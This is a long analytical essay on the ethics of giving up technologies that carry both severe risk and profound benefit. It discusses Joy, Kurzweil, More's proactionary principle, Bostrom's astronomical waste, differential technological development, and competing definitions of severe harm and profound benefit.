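Most of the products in the early debate about precaution, such as pesticides and food additives, had substitutes, so people lost fairly little by refusing one. Around 2000, people began to argue about technologies that might end most disease or poverty. Refusing one of these could leave billions of people sick or poor for longer, and several writers began to argue that this loss was itself a moral objection to refusal.

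### Joy's case for giving up lines of research

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave a short talk in October 1999 called *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*. He hoped that genetics, faster computers and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) would help eliminate disease and poverty, but he expected them to be harder to control than the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. The new technologies would probably be small and portable, so small groups could misuse them.

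In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published an expanded version, in which Joy called for "relinquishment". He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was concerned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and particularly feared things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs or tiny robots that multiply out of control.

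Joy accepted that these fields might bring enormous benefits, but he rejected the technologies because he thought they also made severe harm more likely, as the harm-first reading requires. His proposal went further than a ban on particular products, because the same knowledge can lead to many different products.

### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears and had helped to prompt them. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He defended only "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs rather than whole fields such as nanotechnology, or all technology, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted.

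Kurzweil's main argument was that benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better treatments for AIDS, and the skills behind them could also produce a weapon. Many industries were making their products smaller for different reasons, so nobody could stop nanotechnology by canceling a single project. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments had to stop because someone might misuse the technology.

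In one example of narrow relinquishment, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed a guideline that researchers should not build physical things that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server instead of containing them, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying.

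Such designs remove much of the conflict between the harm condition and the benefit condition, because the safer machine can do most of the same useful work. But Kurzweil noted that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic instructions. Narrow relinquishment is therefore harder to apply to engineered pathogens, which he and Joy expected to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology.

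Kurzweil also thought that giving up whole fields would make people less safe, because research would continue underground and terrorists might end up with most of the expertise. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) added that broad bans would prevent people from developing defences. His example was "blue goo", a kind of police robot that might one day fight "gray goo", nanoscale robots that copy themselves without limit.

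He supported this with the history of computer viruses. He estimated that they had done less than a tenth of 1% as much damage as computers and networks had done good, and that defenders had kept up because knowledge about viruses was widely available. He expected an even stronger response to anything lethal. This is weak evidence about severe harm, though, because defenders learned from thousands of attacks that did limited damage, whereas a society might not survive the first attack with a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

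Kurzweil's appeal to the more distant past has a similar problem. He wrote that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live with enough nuclear weapons to destroy all mammalian life, yet few people in 2000 would have gone back to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives people led then. This is good evidence that technology has brought great benefits, but weak evidence that the nuclear risk was worth taking, because few people would have survived a nuclear war to regret it.

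### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More made a stronger moral objection to Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), where he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. More accepted that relinquishment would be right if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm, but he denied both conditions. He thought there was practically no chance of getting the whole world to comply. He also called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", and objected that relinquishment would leave billions of people suffering from hunger, illness and ageing.

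More added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he also valued knowledge and progress. He was directly rejecting the harm-first reading. But he did not say how much additional risk of extinction he would accept for them, and without a limit his view can't settle a case where the risk is large.

In 2004 he turned these objections into a general rule, the proactionary principle, after an online summit held by the Extropy Institute. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), it was an answer to people who used precaution against stem cell therapies, regenerative medicine and longer lives. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, started from the value of people's freedom to innovate and drew several demands from it:

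- People who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof.
- They must count the costs of the restriction itself and the opportunities lost by giving up the technology, as well as the risks of whatever people would use in its place.
- Natural risks, such as infection and famine, count in the same way as risks from technology.
- Restrictions are worth considering only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the technology also has benefits, the harm counts for less when people could easily adapt to it.
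- Any restriction must be proportionate to the probable effects.

A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), asks people to count lost opportunities "as fully as direct effects" and to set a date for reconsidering each decision. In a near-final draft later that year, More (2005) added that people weigh the same values differently and should make their own trade-offs where possible. Letting people choose makes sense for a medicine whose risks fall mostly on the patient, but not for a pathogen that could infect everyone.

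Econlib (2007) interprets the principle as an application of opportunity cost, the economic idea that whatever one gives up by making a choice counts against that choice. On this view, progress that someone prevented is as real a loss as visible damage, even though people never see it.

More also argued that restrictions can damage health by making people poorer, and that widespread precaution in the past would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. The historical claim depends on misreading precaution as a demand for proof of absolute safety. A rule that applied only to severe harm would have given little reason to reject chlorinated water, which protected people from deadly infections.

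The proactionary principle differs from precaution mainly when a technology makes both severe harm and profound benefit more probable. A rule based only on harm would reject technology A from the invented example. Under the proactionary principle, rejecting A counts as a loss of the 40 points it adds to the probability of profound benefit, so A goes ahead unless its opponents can show that the harm outweighs this loss.

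Technology B makes both severe harm and profound benefit less probable. Precaution permits B because it lowers the risk of harm. The proactionary principle also permits B, because it counts lost opportunities against restrictions rather than technologies. It would count them against B only if B were itself a way of restricting other technologies, such as a surveillance system that enforced a ban on research. The benefit condition is broader because it counts the lost benefit against B in either case.

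Max More accused supporters of precaution of unfairly shifting the burden of proof to innovators, but his own principle shifts it to the innovators' opponents. This may not matter when there is plenty of evidence. But most new technologies come with little evidence, so the burden of proof decides the outcome, and carefully counting the harms of allowing or refusing a technology has no effect.

The principle is also poorly suited to extinction risks. It puts proven threats ahead of hypothetical ones and immediate threats ahead of distant ones, but extinction caused by a new technology remains hypothetical until it happens. It does put irreversible effects ahead of temporary ones, though only as its last priority. And a small chance of extinction might not be "significantly probable", even though the expected harm could be enormous.

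In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, the writer Kevin Kelly based a simpler version on the limits of early testing. Early carmakers worried about exploding engines and failing brakes. Pollution, traffic jams and road deaths became major problems only when cars were common, so no small trial would have revealed them. Kelly concluded that people should keep testing technologies while they are in use, compensate anyone they harm, and find better uses for harmful technologies rather than prohibit them. For instance, he would stop spraying the insecticide DDT on crops but use it in homes against malaria.

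People learn well this way from only some kinds of harm. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in their first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. He argues that markets correct dangers well when customers suffer them immediately and obviously, but badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or falls on other people.

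### Bostrom's argument from the size of the benefit

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted a much larger loss than More did by considering the people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. Stars are already burning energy that a more advanced civilisation could use to support good lives, so every delay in reaching them means fewer such lives.

To estimate the loss, he started with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, each star might power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

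Bostrom also gave a figure for people who think only biological humans should count. If each star could support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster could support 10²³, and the loss would still be more than 10 trillion potential lives per second. The exact numbers do not matter to the argument, as long as they are huge.

Extinction would prevent settlement entirely, and Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, even though the benefits lost through delay seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible.

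A simple model gives this figure. Suppose settlement would produce the same value every year for *T* years, and that humanity has a probability *P* of achieving it. The expected value is proportional to *P* × *T*. A precaution that raises the probability by Δ but delays settlement by *d* years changes this to (*P* + Δ) × (*T* − *d*). The precaution is worthwhile if *d* is less than Δ*T*/(*P* + Δ). Since *P* + Δ cannot exceed 1, any delay shorter than Δ*T* is worth accepting. If *T* is a billion years and Δ is 0.01, Δ*T* is 10 million years. A delay of ten years would be worth accepting to reduce the risk by 1 in 100 million.

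Bostrom therefore thought utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, could simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!". His later paper *Existential Risk* calls the corresponding rule "maxipok", maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok takes account of probabilities.

This is a harm-first rule, even though the argument for it starts from the size of the benefit. On this view, extinction is so bad mainly because it would destroy an enormous future, while a delay would lose only a tiny part of that future. The argument doesn't support permanently giving up a technology that settlement depends on. Such a ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential. He and Joy might agree on a pause, but not on permanently giving up a necessary technology.

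Maxipok also depends on which outcomes count as acceptable. In the invented example, if a future with neither severe harm nor profound benefit is acceptable, the rule counts against technology A, which raises the probability of severe harm from 10% to 15%, and supports B, which lowers it to 2%. But if that future is a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, only profound benefit is acceptable. The rule then supports A, which raises the probability of an acceptable outcome from 20% to 60%, and counts against B, which lowers it to 5%.

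### What the argument assumes about future people

Most of the people counted in Bostrom's argument will never exist if humanity goes extinct. He also considered a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. If nobody alive today could survive to see space settlement, extinction would shorten about 6 billion lives by an average of perhaps 40 years. Bostrom thought this loss of 240 billion years of life was comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk of extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

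Speed matters more if some people alive now might live long enough to share in the settlement. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs, such as halting ageing, below about 1%. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before the breakthroughs arrive, so a benefit large enough to make safety the priority on another view could favour speed on this one.

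The argument also assumes that future well-being counts as much as present well-being. Bostrom said that some discounting of the future would not change his conclusion that delayed settlement wastes enormous value, which is right if the discount is small enough. But discounting has a much larger effect on the comparison between delay and risk. If value falls by 1% with each year of delay, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the value of the future. Reducing existential risk by a percentage point is then worth a delay of only a year or two, instead of 10 million years.

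The argument also assumes that lives in a settled universe would be worth living. Bostrom called this assumption weak, meaning easy to grant, because people usually think even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to cross space could probably provide decent conditions. Someone who gives special weight to extreme suffering, as Knutsson does, would want stronger evidence that it would be rare.

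Later writers have mostly focused on the argument's point about extinction. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that authors who use the phrase typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay.

The argument gives a good reason to care about safety, but the rule is hard to use even for someone who accepts all the assumptions. If a 1-in-100-million change in risk matters as much as a decade of progress, almost any technology could matter more through its effect on existential risk than through its direct benefits. Nobody can measure effects that small, and often nobody knows whether a technology would raise or lower the risk.

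### Changing the order of technologies

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) had already proposed a more practical approach called "differential technological development". This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

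He preferred this to relying on bans because he thought a technology with great commercial potential was probably impossible to stop. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm. But a single violation might be fatal if it released a destructive robot that could copy itself in nature. People may still be able to influence when a technology arrives and what protections exist by then.

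This changes the baseline for the harm condition. If a technology will arrive anyway, refusing it now delays it, which reduces the risk only if people are better prepared when it arrives.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg uses two imagined histories to show why the order of technologies and discoveries matters. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they might have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas. If people had developed space rockets before discovering radioactivity, they might have settled other planets by the time nuclear weapons existed, making extinction through nuclear war much less likely.

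He distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, such as carbon capture equipment at power plants, from those that defend against it and those that substitute for it. Substitutes are especially useful under the principle because they can preserve the benefit without the dangerous technology. Defences may leave the danger in place and have to keep up with it.

One of Bostrom's examples was superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's. He thought it would be better to develop it before nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, he thought, and it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

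Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk if it comes first but only 2% if superintelligence already exists to help. With superintelligence first, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.98, or about 78%. With nanotechnology first, it is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Superintelligence should come first however dangerous it is, as long as its own risk is the same in either order and it makes nanotechnology safer.

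Either assumption could be wrong. If waiting gave researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10%, developing nanotechnology first would give an 81% chance of survival. Nielsen objects to the other assumption because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, which would make nanotechnology more dangerous.

### When protection depends on the danger

The advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is hardest to follow when a protective technology cannot exist without a dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous technology adds a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until a protective technology is ready. The protective technology would remove both this risk and an older 0.2% annual risk, such as that from natural pandemics. Developing it takes ten years if work starts when the dangerous technology arrives. If people first spend 20 years on the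 parts that don't require the dangerous technology, they can finish the rest within three years of its arrival.

| Policy | Risk within 10 years | Risk within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop the dangerous technology | 2% | 18% |
| Develop it now | 11% | 11% |
| Prepare for 20 years, then develop it | 2% | 7% |

Developing the technology now clearly makes catastrophe more probable over ten years than never developing it, so the harm condition holds, but it makes catastrophe less probable over a century, so the condition fails. The two policies are equally risky over about 60 years. A judgment about the technology is therefore incomplete without a time period, and a short period favours refusal.

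Preparing first is the best policy here because it shortens the time when the danger exists without the protection. The same reasoning can support going faster later. Once the dangerous technology exists, finishing the protection a year sooner removes a year of the 1% risk.

This result depends on the older threat. Without it, never developing the dangerous technology would carry no risk, and the protective technology would be pointless. This is a problem for Kurzweil's argument about blue goo. The need for robots that fight gray goo is a reason to continue with nanotechnology only if someone would build gray goo anyway, or if the robots would also protect people from something else.

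### Nielsen's doubts

Differential technological development requires people to know which technologies are protective, and Nielsen doubts that the category is clear enough to be useful. He accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials. But the approach is supposed to guide decisions about the long-term effects of new technologies, and informed people disagree about many of those effects.

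A missile shield looks defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first, because the country has less reason to fear retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might let governments and companies control people's thoughts. Bostrom later listed some forms of geoengineering among the technologies to avoid, although many people see it as a defence against climate change. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who keeps it from the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall.

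Nielsen also suspected that judgments depend on what people currently fear. In 2002 many people worried about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, so Bostrom could present superintelligence as protection. By 2024 the fears had reversed, and he thought few people would still classify work on superintelligence as protective, although he found it plausible that using superintelligence for protection might be essential.

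These doubts weaken the case for a fixed list of good and bad technologies more than they weaken the idea that the order of development matters. The missile shield's effect depends on how rival countries respond, and the effect of a brain-computer interface depends partly on who owns it and how secure it is. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent evaluators with different backgrounds. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Even a ban that only delays a dangerous technology may give people time to develop protection against it.

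## What counts as severe harm and as profound benefit, 2013 to 2026

People who agree about what a technology will do can still disagree about whether its effects are severe or profound enough for the principle to apply. This problem is separate from Nielsen's doubts, which were about predicting the effects. Since 2013, several writers have proposed definitions, mostly for other purposes, and a technology's effects often meet one definition but not another.

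### Three thresholds for severe harm

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk covers much more than extinction. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, list its four classes:

- Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which means roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that are feasible.
- Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stops advancing.
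- Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is flawed beyond repair.
- Humanity reaches maturity but then ruins its prospects before fulfilling them.

Bostrom set a lower threshold, the devastation of civilisation, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defined it as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. World GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression.

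Another threshold concerns "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example among vast populations spread over many star systems.

| Technology and its result | Existential (2013) | Devastation (2019) | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A germ kills 2 billion people and the survivors rebuild | No | Yes | No |
| A germ quickly kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
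| Worldwide surveillance peacefully ends invention for good | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious software spreads through a thriving interstellar civilisation, and 1% of it is in agony | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Five semi-skilled people can build a small nuclear bomb in a year | No | Probably not | No |

The first germ resembles what Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", in which a small team could make an agent that kills billions after a single release. If the survivors rebuild, humanity keeps most of its potential, so the 2013 definition would not cover this event even though it would be the deadliest in history. The surveillance system kills nobody and need not shrink the economy, but it fits one of the 2013 classes because it leaves a world that can never advance. The suffering software is hard to classify because people disagree about whether misery on that scale makes an otherwise excellent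 future "flawed beyond repair".

Bostrom lowered the threshold for severe harm in 2019 because he wanted to know when people should accept drastic remedies, such as universal surveillance or a world government. He thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. This suggests that the right threshold depends on the remedy. Giving up one weapon design is a far smaller sacrifice than watching everyone on Earth, so a harm well short of devastation could justify it. A more severe harm would be needed to justify giving up a technology that might end most disease. But raising the threshold as the lost benefit grows means weighing harm against benefit, which the harm-first reading is supposed to avoid.

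Any numerical threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Cremer and Kemp note that definitions of a global catastrophe tend to require the deaths of around 10% of humanity, about 400 million fewer people than Bostrom's figure. They also doubt that anyone can separate existential risks from lesser catastrophes, because nobody knows which disasters would change humanity's long-run course. This is a bigger problem for the 2013 definition than for definitions based on deaths or GDP, which people can measure.

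A threshold based on the world's population can miss the destruction of a whole people. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that existential risk researchers have paid remarkably little attention to work on genocide, partly because of Bostrom's narrow terms. A weapon that allowed a government to exterminate a nation of 20 million would kill about a quarter of 1% of humanity, too few to meet any of the three thresholds. Bostrom grants that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as civilisation-destroying for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia. A share of the world's population should probably not be the principle's only test of severe harm, since it would be odd to ignore such cases.

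### How a technology could devastate civilisation

Bostrom's 15% figure is part of a larger argument, in which he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

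Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

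He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Mass destruction becomes easy. His example is an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states gain a strong reason to cause mass destruction. A technology for tracking missile submarines, for instance, could remove the threat of retaliation that deters a first strike.
- A great many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming.
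- A technology carries a hidden risk, so people cause a disaster by accident after taking ordinary care.

The submarine tracker injures nobody, but it could meet the harm condition more clearly than many weapons do. Each glass-and-metal bomb would destroy only one city, far less than 15% of humanity, but there would be many bombs. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment, which today means over 8,000 people. The test for severe harm should therefore count the combined harm from all the uses people would make of a technology.

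Screening users helps surprisingly little once a technology is easy to use. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. If it could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, there is only about a 10% chance that the original number of willing people would be enough and half that number would not.

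The harm condition is difficult to apply to hidden risks because the evidence beforehand may look reassuring. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had correctly calculated earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the calculation about yield rather than the one about the atmosphere.

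A technology can meet the harm condition without being a black ball, since it only has to make severe harm more likely than at the baseline. Bostrom's practical advice also covers such technologies. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make weapons material easier to produce, because he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for the danger. Weighing harm against benefit is easy in this case because the benefit is small.

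### Hope, flourishing and basic needs

Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined a profound benefit by first defining its opposite. According to *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, they began by defining an existential catastrophe as extinction. But this leaves out futures in which humanity suffers indefinitely, and cases in which humanity has a tiny chance of escape are also awkward. They settled on an event that causes the loss of most expected value. They then defined an "existential eucatastrophe" as an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and existential hope as the chance of such an event.

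These definitions are not fully symmetrical. Suppose futures score from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible, and the expected value is now 80. A catastrophe could reduce it to 10, but no event could raise it by more than a quarter, which is hardly "much more". If the expected value is now 10, an event could multiply it several times. Greaves instead describes the inverse of existential catastrophes as events that are as good as those catastrophes are bad. A catastrophe loses more than half the expected value, which is more than 40 points if we start from 80, when the most we can gain is 20. If we start from 10, a catastrophe could lose just over 5 points, so a rise to 16 would match some catastrophes. What counts as a profound benefit therefore depends on how good people's prospects already are.

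The essay series *Better Futures* argues that those prospects are poor even if humanity survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes avoiding futures with almost no value from improving the futures in which people survive. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, which announced the series, claims that survival alone would probably bring only a small fraction of the possible value.

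MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* (flourishing) is the expected value of the future if people avoid that loss. For example, if *S* is 80% and *F* is 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 8%. Raising *S* to 100% would increase this to 10%, while raising *F* to 100% would increase it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. But *Introducing Better Futures* claims only that improving survival and improving flourishing have roughly similar priority, because flourishing is probably harder to influence.

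The technologies that offer existential hope are not always the ones that increase flourishing. If an asteroid were very likely to end humanity, a device to deflect it would greatly raise expected value without raising *F*. A technology could also raise *F* from 10% to 12% while lowering *S* from 80% to 60%. It would improve the futures in which people survive but reduce expected value from 8% to 7.2%, so it would offer no existential hope.

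*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses a definition closer to everyday life. A technology is "transformational" if it profoundly affects many aspects of life, and "beneficial" if people can expect it to create enormous value, depending on how they distribute and use it. The paper's examples include steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors, which shaped human development for decades or centuries. The asteroid device seems not to meet this definition because it does only one job. The three-point seat belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States, but it also seems not to qualify, because it changes little apart from car safety. Semiconductors easily qualify, but they also guide missiles, so it is harder to say whether they have greatly raised the expected value of humanity's whole future.

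The words "depending on how they distribute and use it" matter for the benefit condition. A family of London barber-surgeons invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Doctors widely adopted the instrument only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723, so for about a century most mothers and babies gained nothing from it. Similarly, a cure that its owner sells to only a few people may do little to make a lasting end to disease more probable.

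Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from such technologies. One of their arguments rests on human rights to basic goods such as food, health and shelter, and they accept that it no longer applies once people have these goods. On this argument, ending the extreme poverty that affects about one person in ten would be a profound benefit, but making comfortable people vastly happier would not. Using human rights as the standard would also lower the threshold for harm. They would restrict uses of AI that help authoritarian states watch their citizens, even though these uses would not meet any of the three thresholds for severe harm if only one country were involved.

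### Whether preventing a harm is a benefit

Using some of these definitions together can mean counting the same effect twice. The asteroid device, for example, prevents a severe harm, and under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition that prevention is also an enormous benefit.

Counting prevented harm a second time, as a benefit, can make a harmful technology seem beneficial. In the invented example from the first section, the baseline was a 10% chance of severe harm, a 20% chance of profound benefit and a 70% chance of neither. Suppose technology C lowers the chance of severe harm to 4% and the chance of profound benefit to 2%, and that severe harm is twice as bad as profound benefit is good. The reduction in harm is worth 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 and the lost benefit is worth 0.18, so C makes things worse by 0.06. If someone also lists the prevented harm as a benefit worth 0.12, C seems to make things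 better by 0.06. Doubling the weight of harm relative to benefit from 2 to 4 would give the same result, but no one has argued for the higher ratio.

Double counting also changes how the four readings work. Technology A raises the probabilities of both severe harm and profound benefit, so the both-conditions reading permits it. But if escaping severe harm counts as a profound benefit, A makes that benefit less probable by making severe harm more probable. Both conditions then seem to hold, and the reading forbids A because one fact, the higher probability of severe harm, is counted twice.

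Preventing severe harm can still make a separate profound benefit more probable, because people usually have to survive to enjoy one. In the baseline, the probability is 10% for severe harm, 20% for profound benefit and 70% for all other outcomes. If a technology lowers the probability of severe harm to 4% and leaves the rest in the same proportions, the probability of profound benefit rises to about 21.3%. That gain is real, since some of the probability has moved from severe harm to profound benefit. Assigning every possible future to exactly one outcome before adding up the values avoids counting anything twice. MacAskill and Trammell instead keep the two gains separate by measuring flourishing only in futures where people have survived.

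Harms that are already happening are harder to classify. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom considers a "bleeding world", which steadily loses value because, among other things, existing people keep dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths add up to 15% of the present population in about 20 years. A cure for ageing would count as reducing severe harm if those deaths are classed as severe harm, but as a profound benefit if they are treated as part of the baseline.

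The weighing reading gives the same answer under either label, provided that people count and value the deaths in the same way. The harm-first reading can give different answers, because a cure that carries some risk of catastrophe would be rejected automatically if it were only a benefit, but could be accepted if it also prevented a larger harm. Bostrom's definition of devastation excludes ordinary deaths by requiring a "destructive event", but it's not clear why someone dying of old age should accept that distinction.

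### Sandberg's criteria

*Objectively evil technology* is Sandberg's response to a post by George Dvorsky on the website io9, which listed ten technologies that should never exist. He noticed that nearly all of them threatened mass death, terrible experiences or people's autonomy. Weaponised pathogens are an example of the first, "hell engineering" (the efficient production of extreme suffering) of the second, and mind-reading devices of the third. He proposed that a technology is objectively evil if it meets either of two criteria:

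1. It predictably and substantially increases existential risk "without commensurate benefits".
2. It predictably and significantly increases death, suffering or other bad things, again without commensurate benefits.

This is a weighing rule, because a large enough benefit can excuse the harm under either criterion. It also differs from the principle in that it would usually allow a technology that only made a golden age somewhat less likely, since such a technology would increase neither death nor suffering. The exception is a technology that permanently prevented humanity from fulfilling its potential, because Sandberg counts that as an existential risk.

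He admits that "commensurate" is the difficult word. He asks whether halving the risk from nuclear and biological weapons would justify doubling the risk from superintelligence, and whether a scientific discovery that people will value for the rest of history is worth a tiny risk of extinction. He doesn't say how much benefit would justify a given risk. Bostrom's maxipok rule would give the scientific discovery little or no weight.

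He also worries about the word "significantly." He cites United Nations figures that landmines kill 15,000 to 20,000 people a year, while traffic kills about 1.2 million. A threshold based on deaths alone would therefore rule out cars long before landmines. People tolerate cars because they think the benefits outweigh the deaths, so the second criterion again depends mostly on the comparison with benefits.

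Sandberg then considers limiting the second criterion to technologies intended to increase harm. This would separate landmines from cars, but he thinks it excuses designers too easily. Guillotin believed his machine would reduce suffering, and Gatling said his gun would shrink armies and so reduce deaths. The limit would also exclude Bostrom's third kind of vulnerability, where millions of people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons and nobody wants the result.

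His remaining doubt is that people may be wrong about what is valuable. He finds it conceivable that suffering doesn't matter morally, though he suspects most people would think this unlikely. A more realistic worry is that people overlook what Bostrom calls "quiet values", which may contribute to human dignity but attract less attention than the relief of pain. A world that lost all of them could be very bad even if nobody suffered, as in *Brave New World*. The value of autonomy is also uncertain, because mind-reading might silence the criticism that helps societies correct their mistakes, but a group mind might conceivably keep that advantage without separate individuals. As he puts it, "at least extinct means extinct", so extinction is easier to identify.

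### Whose values define the harm

Cremer and Kemp object on similar grounds to the whole idea of existential risk. They argue that defining harm as lost potential assumes a particular view of which futures are valuable. They call this view the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: that people should explore lives beyond present human limits, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the far future matter most.

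Cremer and Kemp's clearest example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, this society suffers an existential catastrophe because it never reaches technological maturity, which puts it in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone soon. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this classification wrong, and they cite evidence that the beliefs behind it are unusual. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view isn't necessarily false, but they think it is risky to let a small group's values decide which dangers everyone else should accept.

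Toby Ord leaves humanity's "potential" open, taking it to include the whole set of futures available to humanity. He suggests reducing existential risk to a low level and then holding a "Long Reflection", in which people would decide together what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which risks threaten humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. For instance, Ord's account treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but some people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not.

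This reply is strong for stagnation and collapse but much weaker for extinction, which removes every option. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost no one would want to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would eliminate many futures that people with different values could plausibly call good. Keeping options open is therefore a reasonable aim for people who disagree, even if they can't use it to decide which options to give up when options conflict.

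One could also reply that an abstract definition need not include a theory of value. Greaves suggests that the best version of the definition by potential is equivalent to one by expected value. Either could use a scale on which the billion-year society scores very highly, so its lack of progress would be no catastrophe. This answers the objection that lost potential must mean lost technology, but someone still has to choose the scale. Cremer and Kemp worry that abstract definitions hide this choice, whereas Bostrom's version at least states its values openly.

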